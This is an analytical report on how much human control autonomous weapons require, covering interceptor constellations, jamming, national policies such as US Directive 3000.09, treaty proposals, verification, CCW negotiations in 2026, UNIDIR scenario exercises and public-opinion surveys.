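Each satellite has a range of 675 kilometres if no time is allowed for a human decision, and 525 kilometres if a person takes 30 seconds to decide. The area a satellite can cover is proportional to the square of its range, so allowing those 30 seconds means the same protection needs about 1.65 times as many satellites. A constellation of 7,800 would have to grow to nearly 12,900. These figures are illustrative, but they show that engineers can calculate how many more satellites human approval would require. A government under pressure to cut costs may be tempted to do without that approval.

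The missiles these interceptors target usually have nobody in them, but a rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts can look much like a missile in its first minutes. In January 1995, a Norwegian rocket launched to study the northern lights set off Russia's early-warning system, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. An automatic interceptor that destroyed such a rocket could start a war. Governments can reduce this danger by giving notice of launches, and the United States could keep automatic fire off unless it already had good reason to expect an attack. Interceptors for the middle of a missile's flight, which the programme is also testing, would give people more time to decide.

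### Whether remote places need less control

People often say that autonomous weapons are acceptable in remote places. In the foreword to UNODA (2017), a collection of papers on autonomous weapons, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, observed that such systems were already in use in limited environments such as the open seas, "generally far from civilian populations". She was describing practice, not recommending it, but the distance from civilians helps to explain why few governments object to a gun that fires automatically over the ocean.

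The claim has considerable merit. Where there are fewer civilians, a mistaken identification is less likely to kill one. Military targets also tend to be more distinct, and there are fewer objects, such as buses and hotels, whose status as targets depends on who is using them. The commander may also be able to check the whole area before launch, which would be impossible in a town.

However, expected civilian harm is not always lower where there are fewer civilian objects. If one attack in 1,000 at sea sinks a ferry and kills 1,000 people, the average is one civilian death per attack. A weapon on land would have the same average if one attack in four destroyed a car and killed the four people inside. The weapon at sea might seem to have an excellent record until it sank a ferry, even though nobody would approve a land weapon with the same average.

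Remote places can also become crowded. At the ICRC meeting, one participant thought autonomy was easier to develop at sea because there was less clutter, and another replied that scientific and industrial vehicles were making this less and less true. Fishing fleets follow the fish, and when fighting closes one shipping lane, merchant ships crowd into another. Weapons sent to remote places are often those that search longest, which gives other ships more time to arrive.

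A mistake far from land can also widen a war, even when few civilians are nearby. A cargo ship may have a Greek owner, a Liberian flag and a Filipino crew, so a single missile can anger several neutral governments. Germany's submarine attacks on neutral shipping helped bring the United States into the First World War in 1917.

Finally, armed forces sometimes use a weapon in a different environment from the one it was built for. In the same UNODA collection, Neil Davison of the ICRC explains that a legal review judges a weapon by the circumstances in which a state intends and expects to use it, so approval for the open ocean is little evidence that the weapon would be lawful in a harbour. Armed forces under pressure use what they have. Russia, for example, has fired S-300 missiles, which it built to shoot down aircraft, at Ukrainian cities. Even CAPTOR might have been used in coastal waters,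 since the VP-4 Association mentions a possible modification for them. Moving Phalanx from ships to land as C-RAM went better because engineers first altered the shells and narrowed the range of targets.

Remoteness can therefore justify less supervision of a particular attack, if the target is military by nature and the commander has recent information about the area. The weapon still needs a means of confining it to that area, which should, if anything, be more dependable for a weapon that is safe only in mid-ocean than for one that is safe anywhere.

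### Jamming

A weapon that loses its communications link does not have to select its own targets. It can instead return to base, destroy itself or continue to a target that a person has already chosen. Speakers at the ICRC meeting nevertheless named jammed communications as one reason why armed forces want autonomy. The argument is that an enemy will jam the link to a remotely controlled weapon, which will then be useless unless it can select targets by itself.

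One participant asked what would happen if Trophy, an Israeli system that protects vehicles against rockets, lost contact while mounted on an unmanned vehicle. The speaker replied that nobody should use it if communications were unreliable, and that an operator who let it keep operating would be accountable. Some air-defence crews work under a similar rule. According to Iran, the operator who shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people, fired when he could not reach his command centre, although his procedures forbade him to fire without its order.

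If munitions must abort when they lose contact with their operators, an enemy can stop them by jamming. If jamming cuts off 60 of every 100 munitions and all 60 abort, an army has to launch 250 to get the effect of 100. Munitions that can fly home can be used again, but the army still loses time, and soldiers who were counting on the strike may die. A defender of autonomy can reasonably argue that decisions about human control should take those deaths into account.

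When a weapon loses contact, it seems better to decide what it may do by asking what the commander could lawfully have ordered if she had known at launch that there would be no contact. Both sides instead treat the loss of contact itself as decisive. If she was sending a munition against radars in an empty desert, and would have sent it without a link, jamming changes little and the munition can continue. If the attack was lawful only because an operator was watching for refugees on the road, the munition should abort when he can no longer see them, because jamming may make autonomy more useful but the refugees could still be there.

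A rule that a weapon must abort when it loses contact with its operator cannot carry over to the seabed, because a mine like CAPTOR has no such contact once it is laid. Its owner must make every legal judgement when laying it. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 is stricter with drifting mines, requiring them to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control, because their owner cannot know where they will go.

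Enemies often jam satellite navigation together with the control link, so a munition may lose contact with its supervisor and track of its position at the same time, much like a drifting mine. It can estimate its position from its own movements, but even a good aircraft system typically drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, and cheap ones drift much faster. Boulanin and colleagues recommend compensating for possible jamming with tighter limits on targets and fail-safe mechanisms. One such limit would be a search area that shrinks as uncertainty about the weapon's position grows.

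Engineers also have to decide how long a munition can be without a signal before it aborts. A munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 800 metres in 30 seconds, which matters far more over a village than over empty desert. If the limit is too short, munitions will abort whenever a hill blocks the signal, and the units using them will look for a way to disable the function.

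## Competing rules for where the limits should fall

Few officers would object if a munition that had lost its radio link continued over an empty desert but aborted over a road full of refugees. But governments disagree about whether each army should make such rules for itself or all should be bound by a treaty. There are four main kinds of proposal.

| Rule | What it forbids | What it allows | On what condition |
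|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law is enough | Attacks that IHL already forbids | Any weapon that someone can use lawfully | Each state chooses the form of human control |
| Two-tier approach | Certain autonomous weapons, such as those that target people | All other autonomous weapons | Users keep to limits on targets, area, time and the like |
| Same control for every weapon | Any attack without the required control | Any attack with it | For example, a person approves each attack |
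| Control that varies | Attacks with less control than the weapon and place require | Weaker control in some cases | The case fits an agreed exception or passes a test |

The rules can overlap. A treaty could ban weapons that target people and then vary the control it requires over the rest.

### Leaving the form of control to each state

Russia defends existing law most openly and sees no need for new restrictions. In the United Nations transcript of September 2026, its delegate says that autonomous weapons have large advantages that could reduce harm in war.

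The American position is less dismissive. At the same meeting, the United States asked for more work on how existing rules apply to these weapons and on when a modified weapon needs a new review. It also wanted states to share information voluntarily about their practice. In November, however, it opposed binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Israel is close to the American view and treats the measures in the GGE's text as optional tools.

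This position has some merit. States have managed to apply IHL to submarines and aircraft, and it already binds them, whereas a treaty might take years. A detailed rule written for the sensors of 2026 could also be outdated by 2036.

General rules leave room for very different practices. One army might conclude that the law requires an operator to watch a munition over a town, another that a ten-minute time limit is enough, and both would say that they comply. Austria warned of such a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A state that would leave the form of control to each government can only hope that practice converges.

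### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level suits every weapon and situation. A commander who sets a munition's target type, area and time may therefore meet the standard without watching the attack.

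The directive also requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it, unless the weapon is exempt. Each review includes the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and an under secretary responsible for either research or acquisition. They consider, among other things, whether the weapon can finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, whether it will stop or ask an operator for instructions.

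Four categories do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jammers.

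Weapons in these categories still need testing and a legal review, and weapons outside them are not banned. Michael Horowitz, who ran the experiments on automation bias and was then the responsible Pentagon official, said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. A newer law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver, with its reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

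This procedure seems better than a bare promise to obey the law, because named officials have to question the engineers while the design can still change. Its weakness is that the government that wrote it can rewrite it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November, so the latest known text is from January 2023. DoD ManTech reported that one official called that text "a clarification, not a major change" from the 2012 version.

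The memorandum gives little detail about what the update should contain. It does call for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This definition is closer to letting people veto a system's actions than to requiring their approval.

American targeting doctrine is moving the same way. According to a Bloomberg report, republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an April 2026 revision contrasts today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It warns against over-reliance on AI, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Still, the revision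 shows how "appropriate levels" could shift from requiring human approval to requiring only that a human can veto an action, even if the wording stays the same.

### Limits in AI companies' contracts

Some Pentagon suppliers have tried to set their own limits. Anthropic, whose AI models the Pentagon used on its classified networks, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The company and the Pentagon fell out over this, according to NDTV.

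OpenAI published part of its agreement with the Pentagon early in 2026. The agreement rules out using the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy, so if the Pentagon rewrote Directive 3000.09 to require less human control, the clause would restrict less too.

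The June memorandum works against such limits. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), takes this to cover companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, though the memorandum does not say so in those words. A hidden off switch clearly conflicts with the policy, but it is less clear whether a clause listing forbidden uses does.

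A developer may know better than a general how its software fails, but a company that could switch off a weapon during a battle would endanger soldiers, and voters cannot remove its directors. Contract limits could not replace a general rule, because they cover only one company's product, a competitor can accept the job, and a munition that homes in on radar signals can work without a language model.

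### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

The two-tier approach has wide support, partly because governments mean different things by it. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). That would ban some weapons that armies could lawfully use today, at least in a few places, such as a weapon that attacks soldiers in an otherwise empty desert.

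France told the September meeting that the GGE's report already confirms a division between prohibitions and regulations. Before the report was adopted, however, Türkiye had said that the report's mandatory paragraphs only reflect existing obligations. If that is right, the prohibited tier covers only weapons and uses that were already unlawful, and a government can endorse the two-tier approach without giving anything up. A useful test of a two-tier proposal is whether its prohibitions cover at least one weapon that an army could otherwise use lawfully.

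A real prohibition has an advantage over rules on use because it applies before a war starts, so engineers know what they may not build and customs officers know what they may not let through. The regulated tier lacks this clarity, because its rules must still specify how much control a person needs over, for example, a weapon that hunts tanks. A treaty could set the same requirement for every weapon or vary it by weapon.

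### One level of control for every weapon

A single level of human control for all autonomous weapons would be easy to teach and hard to misunderstand, but choosing that level is difficult. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that uniform rules tend to be too strict or too permissive.

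A rule that requires a person to approve each attack would effectively ban an adequate missile defence, because the sailor who has eight seconds and four incoming missiles can approve only two launches. The Dutch government proposed accepting control at the planning stage, which it called the "wider loop". Under that rule, a commander who chose a target type and a search area yesterday has exercised control over a munition that searches a town for lorries to attack today. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that planning helps little with "dynamic" targeting, in which forces attack targets that turn up during the mission.

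Defenders of a uniform rule could require control that is appropriate to the context, which suits both the ship and the town. However, the amount of control would then still vary, and the person using the weapon would decide how much is enough. Defenders could also settle for a minimum, such as requiring every weapon to have a means of ending its mission and a named person who authorised it. This would help, but a minimum that a ship's gun can meet will not protect a town.

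The most promising reply is to narrow the class of weapons that need approval. If a treaty exempted weapons that can attack only missiles, rockets and shells, requiring approval for all others would have much smaller drawbacks. The requirement would still rule out some weapons that seem fairly harmless to civilians, such as a mine that attacks submarines in deep water.

### Nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons are one class narrow enough for a single rule. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US Congress stated in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's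 nuclear decisions. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable promise.

The statement by Biden and Xi covers the decision to launch, while the one by the three Western governments also covers what informs that decision. If a computer reported 200 incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch without any analyst checking the report, the wording that Biden and Xi used would be satisfied, because a human made the decision. The Western governments' promise would also apply to the warning, because it informed the decision.

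Human control over warnings matters at least as much as human control over the final order. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He had no authority to launch, so a promise to keep only the final decision in human hands would have allowed his superiors to replace him with software. Even the broader promise does not keep AI out of early-warning systems, and a president with ten minutes to decide may depend on what the screen shows as heavily as a Patriot crew does.

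All of these promises are political, and nobody verifies them. They also leave out conventional weapons that might strike nuclear forces, so an autonomous mine that sank a submarine carrying nuclear missiles would break none of them.

States will not necessarily accept the same rule for other weapons. A ship under attack cannot wait for a human decision the way a government can when its missile submarines are able to survive a first strike. Nuclear launch decisions are also extremely rare, while an army at war may make thousands of smaller decisions in a day.

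### Strong control by default, with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini instead propose a strong default level of human control that states can relax in defined cases. They use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels of control. By default, a human must select the target, or at least choose it from options that a program suggests. Each exception is an "if-then" rule. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of control.

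| Case | Weakest control they would accept |
|---|---|
| Default | A human chooses among targets that a program suggests |
| Targets that planners already know and have mapped with reasonable certainty | A human approves each attack |
| Targets that turn up during a mission in a structured setting, after a human has confirmed that no civilians are there | A human approves each attack |
| Defence of a site or vehicle with people in it, as with Phalanx and Iron Dome | A human can veto the attack |

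They would never accept a weapon that attacks with no human intervention after activation. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming always count in favour of stronger control because they make a weapon less predictable.

They derive the default from three jobs they think a human must do. Someone has to act as a fail-safe when the weapon is about to break the law, someone has to be accountable, and a moral agent has to make decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants less human control, because nobody can be sure how these weapons will behave in war.

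This proposal deals well with missile defence, which uniform rules handle badly, but it seems too strict about remote places. However empty the area, it requires at least human approval before an attack. It would therefore forbid a radar-hunting munition over uninhabited desert, even if nothing the commander could learn after launch would change her decision. Commanders are often wrong about what is in an area, as Amoroso and Tamburrini could answer, but that is a reason to require recent reconnaissance and a short search, and a flat prohibition would apply even when both requirements were met.

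The proposal may be too lax on defence. The exception depends on what the weapon protects, regardless of what it shoots at, so read literally it covers a Patriot battery that fires at a crewed aircraft. The American exemption for materiel targets is somewhat better, although a crewed boat may also count as materiel.

In *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), Adam Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, accepts that autonomous weapons do not inherently violate the law of war, but thinks they differ enough from earlier weapons to need an additional standard. He considers "meaningful human control" useless as that standard, and potentially harmful, until someone says what it means in practice. His test has three factors: time, geography and discernment.

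Time and geography roughly match the limits on how long and how widely a weapon searches. Geography has to include what is in the area as well as its size, because the munition in the search-area model would make 5,000 times as many mistakes over a town as over a desert of the same size. Discernment is most naturally read as the ability to tell lawful targets from everything else.

A test of factors can treat unusual weapons more sensibly than a scale of levels. A seabed mine that listens for submarines does badly on time, but it might do well enough on the other two factors. The test also leaves more uncertainty. A lawyer can weigh three factors against each other, but an engineer needs to know whether better discernment would allow another hour of searching. Cook also intends the test for proposed weapons, before anyone knows where a commander will send them. A reviewer would therefore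 have to attach conditions of use to the approval, and commanders would have to follow them.

The main objection to varied rules is that exceptions grow. As a small example, the American directive's exemption for defensive weapons covered only the defence of crewed bases and platforms in 2012, but the 2023 version added the defence of uncrewed vehicles. SOFREP's *DOD on Killer AI Robots* recounts that Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University pointed out the change. Part of the case for automatic fire had been that it saved the crew, which doesn't apply to uncrewed vehicles, though an army can reasonably want to protect an expensive drone ship. Similarly, a tank advancing through a town is a crewed vehicle, and if its automatic gun may fire at whatever threatens it, an exception meant for defence also covers an attack.

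*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) allows exceptions only by international agreement, for specific weapons and uses, so a single defence ministry could not add a category by itself. This is a good way to limit growth in the number of exceptions, but it moves the bargaining to the first list. States that own automatic missile defences would not join until the treaty listed those systems, and other states would ask for something in return, so the first list could be long. Exceptions that lapse after ten years unless states renew them might help.

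### What inspectors could verify

How hard it is to check compliance depends more on what a rule regulates than on whether the rule is uniform. Critics also say that nobody could check compliance with varied rules, because an outsider cannot tell which exception applied to a given strike. That is true, but an outsider cannot tell whether a person approved the strike either, so a uniform rule requiring human approval is also hard to check.

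| What the rule requires | What inspectors could examine | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| A limited number of warheads, or a self-destruct mechanism | The weapon itself, by taking it apart | Whether the state has other versions |
| Human approval of each shot | Whether the firing circuit needs a coded signal from an operator | Whether software elsewhere sends the signal |
| A way to call off the attack | The radio link, in tests on a range | Whether anyone was watching in combat |
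| Use only away from civilians | Mission records, satellite images and wreckage | What the commander knew at launch |
| A commander who understands the weapon | Training records and interviews | Whether she thought about it at the time |

In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed improving the evidence by having the state that owns the weapon keep a record of every attack, including the sensor data and the operator's commands. A program would compute a short code from the record, and altering even one image would change the code. The state would give only the code to a treaty organisation and keep the record secret. If the attack killed civilians, the organisation could ask for the record and check that it matched the code.

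This would make it hard to rewrite the record after a scandal, and it would not reveal source code or tactics. It would not stop a state from faking the record at the outset or denying that the weapon was its own. It would also need an organisation to hold the codes, and the CCW has no inspectorate. Amoroso and Tamburrini want any treaty to require transparency and verification, whereas the United States has offered voluntary exchanges.

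Even government officials may not know whether their own projects follow their government's AI principles. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

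Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The principles are also guidance, unlike Directive 3000.09. But if a system's developers cannot say whether anyone will monitor it, foreign inspectors are unlikely to find out by asking them.

Inspectors might also look in the wrong place. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That software may run on a server far from the drone that carries the warhead, in which case taking the drone apart would reveal very little about the software.

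A rule can still be useful even if compliance can't be verified. No inspector monitors the ban on attacking hospitals, yet armies teach it to their soldiers and courts can punish violations. It probably makes sense to combine duties on hardware, which inspectors can check, with duties on commanders, which have to rely on records and investigations, as much of IHL already does.

### Where states stand

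On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The Assembly asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiations". It noted the Secretary-General's call for a binding treaty on the two-tier model but did not itself call for one.

Within days of the GGE's consensus of 4 September 2026, Austria complained to the preparatory meeting that a few delegations, which it did not name, had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. Austria campaigns for a treaty, so its disappointment was predictable, but others shared it. Panama regretted the absence of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, and Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central. The chair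 had answered such criticism in advance by saying that the text was no single delegation's preferred outcome.

In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument, according to an ICRC statement that Anews quotes. Such resolutions are not binding, and an "instrument" need not be a treaty. Fewer states wanted a new treaty, though still over 100 according to a Guardian report that the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua summarised in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

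The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) set out campaigners' call for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Russia held up the talks, according to The Guardian, and the United States also opposed binding rules.

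After a night of bargaining, the parties agreed on 21 November to the weaker two-year mandate, which doesn't settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the conference settled for the word "develop" because some delegations had refused "negotiate". With "develop", a government can take part for two years without conceding that a treaty is the aim. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding instrument remained possible.

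Because the CCW decides by consensus, either Russia or the United States can keep the instrument close to existing law. Supporters of stricter rules could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa, South Korea, India and Russia all warned in September against moving or splitting the talks. The mine ban has almost stopped legal trade in anti-personnel mines, even though China, Russia and the United States never joined. But Russia has laid these mines across much of Ukraine.

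## How hypothetical weapons are used to test the rules

Governments drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons will have to argue about hypothetical weapons and battles. One way to do this systematically is to describe a weapon and its use, apply a rule, then change one feature and see whether the result changes.

Suppose a munition spends 30 minutes searching a fenced army depot in the desert for enemy tanks, while an operator watches and can stop it. One proposed rule lets autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. Another requires that a person be able to stop each attack. Both rules allow this use. If the munition searches instead for civilian lorries that the army has borrowed, only the first rule forbids the attack. If it searches for tanks but has no radio link, so the operator cannot stop it, only the second rule forbids the attack. If the link works but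 the depot is next to a crowded market, both rules still allow the attack, although the danger to civilians is far greater.

The market is the most useful of these changes because it shows that neither rule takes account of place. If a verdict stays the same when a feature changes, the feature may be unimportant or the rule may overlook it. To tell which, people need a standard to compare the verdict with. Lawyers can use existing IHL, negotiators can use what they meant their draft to cover, and survey researchers can use public opinion.

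### An apartment block in Beta Prime

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published the scenario compendium by Persi Paoli and colleagues in June 2026, after first announcing it as a "field manual". It is meant mainly for lawyers, officers and officials, and more than 20 military, technical, legal and academic experts contributed. One volume covers a war between two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, with ten scenarios on land, eleven at sea and eight in the air. Another covers a war between Alpha and an armed group.

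In the first land scenario, Alpha's troops are approaching the city of Beta Prime. Beta's forces hold three adjacent apartment buildings, which Alpha believes contain a command post, two infantry platoons on the middle floors and an anti-tank team higher up. Some residents have left, but others are still moving around the district. Smoke is interfering with Alpha's sensors. Alpha's commander thinks the defenders may move deeper into the city or reinforce neighbouring sectors if he waits. He is allowed to attack only targets his forces have positively identified.

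Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that an autonomous weapon here could strike the command post and firing positions, return fire, or protect troops as they advance. They don't specify a weapon, so that each army can test its own. Suppose Alpha has a drone that detects the flash of a gun in a window and shoots at it. The questions in the table condense some of those in the compendium, and the answers are for this invented drone.

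| Question | Answer for the drone | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| What does it identify as a target? | The flash and heat of a gunshot | In practice it targets the person holding the gun |
| Can it recognise someone who is out of the fight? | No | It may shoot a gunner who has just been wounded |
| Can it recognise medics, and do its training data include the emblem used locally? | No | A medic who reaches the gunner is in danger |
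| Can it detect civilians and hold fire? | Only if they are visible at the window | Somebody else must judge who is behind the wall |
| Can it tell when smoke has degraded its sensors? | Yes, if engineers add a check | It should stop when the check fails |
| Does the law require a human to take the precautions? | Lawyers disagree | An army must choose a reading before it can design the controls |

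The drone has one advantage over a weapon that looks for human shapes. Someone shooting at soldiers from a window is normally taking part in the fighting at that moment, whatever he is wearing. A lawyer might therefore allow the drone to be used for a few minutes against a building that seemed to contain only soldiers, provided it fired within about a second of the flash. The ICRC's proposed ban would still forbid it, because its target profile represents people.

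The compendium gives favourable, adverse and uncertain versions of each condition. In the favourable version of the risk to civilians, Alpha has confirmed that the lower floors are empty. In the adverse version, civilians are on those floors and near the entrances. Their presence could make the attack unlawful under existing law if the expected harm became excessive, but it does not affect the ICRC's ban on targeting people.

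Now suppose the drone homes in on the command post's radio transmitter. A military radio is military by nature, so the drone might satisfy the ICRC's rule on targets. A drone that attacked the building would not, because an apartment block is a military objective only while the enemy uses it. Either drone could kill a family on the floor below, and the ICRC's separate limit on using autonomous weapons near civilians would do more to protect them than its rule on targets.

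Users can also work backwards from the scenario to the technical requirements. If the floors are 3 metres apart and the drone aims at the middle of one, a vertical error of more than 1.5 metres puts the shot on the wrong floor. At 500 metres, that is an angular error of about 0.17 degrees. An engineer can test for this more easily than for a general instruction to be precise.

Changing one condition at a time can miss how conditions interact. For example, electronic interference may matter little while the building is empty but a great deal once civilians return. This scenario has seven conditions with three versions each, which makes 2,187 possible combinations. Starting with seven favourable conditions and changing one at a time covers only 15 of them. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend starting simply and adding complexity gradually, and they let users combine changes. It would make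 sense to start by combining the conditions that seem most likely to occur together, such as smoke and a lost video link.

### Exercises with officials and experts

The compendium contains no legal conclusions. The exercise leader is supposed to stay neutral, record every change to the scenario and bring participants back to the case when they drift into general debate. Two delegations may therefore reach opposite legal conclusions about the same drone. That can still be useful if the exercise shows whether they disagree about the facts, the drone's abilities or the law.

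The disagreement often seems to be about the law and to predate autonomous weapons. UNIDIR's *Regional Perspectives on the Application of IHL to LAWS* (2025), a report on consultations with states and experts, found that many of the differences were long-standing and that these weapons amplify them. For example, several of the compendium's questions assume that people are civilians in case of doubt, but until 2023 the Pentagon's law-of-war manual denied that customary law contained such a presumption. Two lawyers who disagree about this could reach different verdicts on the drone even if they agreed on what it can do.

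The same consultations found that scenario exercises were a good way to bring together people from different parts of government, universities and industry. They also found that states were not yet ready to agree on a single interpretation of the law, but were interested in practical measures for complying with it. This is somewhat encouraging, because armies can agree on a measure such as testing a drone in smoke even if they disagree about why the law requires it.

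SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, has worked on the same problem for longer. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) set out to identify the limits in existing law and the type and degree of human involvement it requires. According to ICRC (2021), their study identified the questions that states would need to answer first. SIPRI then held an expert workshop in November 2022, which informed *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023). The experts started from the undisputed premise that autonomous weapons must comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), but it remained unclear or disputed what some of its main rules permit, prohibit and require.

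Bruun (2024) uses scenarios in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* to identify possible limits and requirements for a new instrument. This is a different task from applying existing law, because the fact that existing law allows a weapon in some scenario doesn't show that a treaty should allow it too.

### What a draft would catch

Delegates to the GGE could practise on the compendium at four UNIDIR workshops during their final session. UNODA lists them from 8.30 to 10 a.m. on the first four days, each with different scenarios. In the formal meetings that followed, delegates tested the draft against hypothetical weapons of their own.

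Switzerland's example of a weapon sent against all the tanks in a populated area was at least partly successful, because under the chair's explanation of the definition, such a weapon could not be excluded. Brazil's example of a weapon that hunts one chosen target for days did not change the wording. A hypothetical weapon can expose a gap in a draft, but states may still prefer to leave the gap open.

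In the ICRC's example of a bus that returns to civilian service, only the bus's use changes, so better sensors of the same kind would not help. The example is a stronger argument for limiting targets than one in which a weapon mistakes a bus for a tank, because a manufacturer could reply to the latter that the weapon's next version will be better.

Governments also choose cases that favour the outcome they want. When Ireland proposed human control throughout an operation, Singapore raised the example of an air-defence weapon that has seconds to respond. The example was fair and showed that the proposal might need an exception, but it was no reason to drop the proposal for munitions that spend hours searching for targets.

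### What surveys find

The Martens clause refers to the "dictates of public conscience", so campaigners for a ban often cite opinion polls. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports a December 2020 Ipsos poll in 28 countries, in which 62 per cent of respondents opposed using lethal autonomous weapons and 21 per cent supported it. The poll did not describe a particular use. Some respondents may have imagined a robot hunting people through a city, while others may have opposed war in general.

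In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) used two survey experiments to test whether context affects Americans' support for autonomous weapons. Support for developing the weapons rose when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and support for using them rose when doing so would protect American troops. He concluded that opposition to the weapons depends on the circumstances.

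In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested how accuracy affects people's preference between human-controlled and autonomous drones. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, a Nigerian insurgent group, in which a commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village. Respondents said whether they preferred to use a drone whose pilot chooses the target or one whose software does. The researchers randomly varied what they told respondents about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

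| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Change in the odds of choosing the autonomous drone, compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No information | | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | × 2.0 | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | × 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | × 1.2 (not statistically significant) | about 66% |

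The odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who chose the other one. Rosendorf and colleagues report the 7 per cent and the changes in the odds, and the other shares are rough calculations from these figures. Support for the autonomous drone jumps when it becomes somewhat safer than the piloted one, but making it much safer adds little. About a third of respondents still preferred the piloted drone.

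Respondents had to choose one of the two drones, and without further information they had little reason to prefer the autonomous one, so the 7 per cent figure does not show that the other 93 per cent wanted a ban. In a separate survey of 300 Americans who read the same story, people guessed that the autonomous drone had a 55 per cent risk of misidentifying its target, compared with 37 per cent for the piloted drone. But even those who thought the risks were about equal tended to prefer the piloted drone, so fear of mistakes probably does not fully explain the preference.

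Responsibility seemed to matter less to respondents than philosophers might expect. Telling them that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths had no significant effect on their choice, although in another survey 57 per cent thought legal accountability would be harder to establish with an autonomous drone. In that survey, 71 per cent saw no difference between the drones in respect for human dignity, but 41 per cent thought it was less ethical for a program to kill someone than for a pilot to. Some respondents in the main experiment gave reasons closer to mercy than to dignity, including one who wrote, "Humans have compassion, computers don't."

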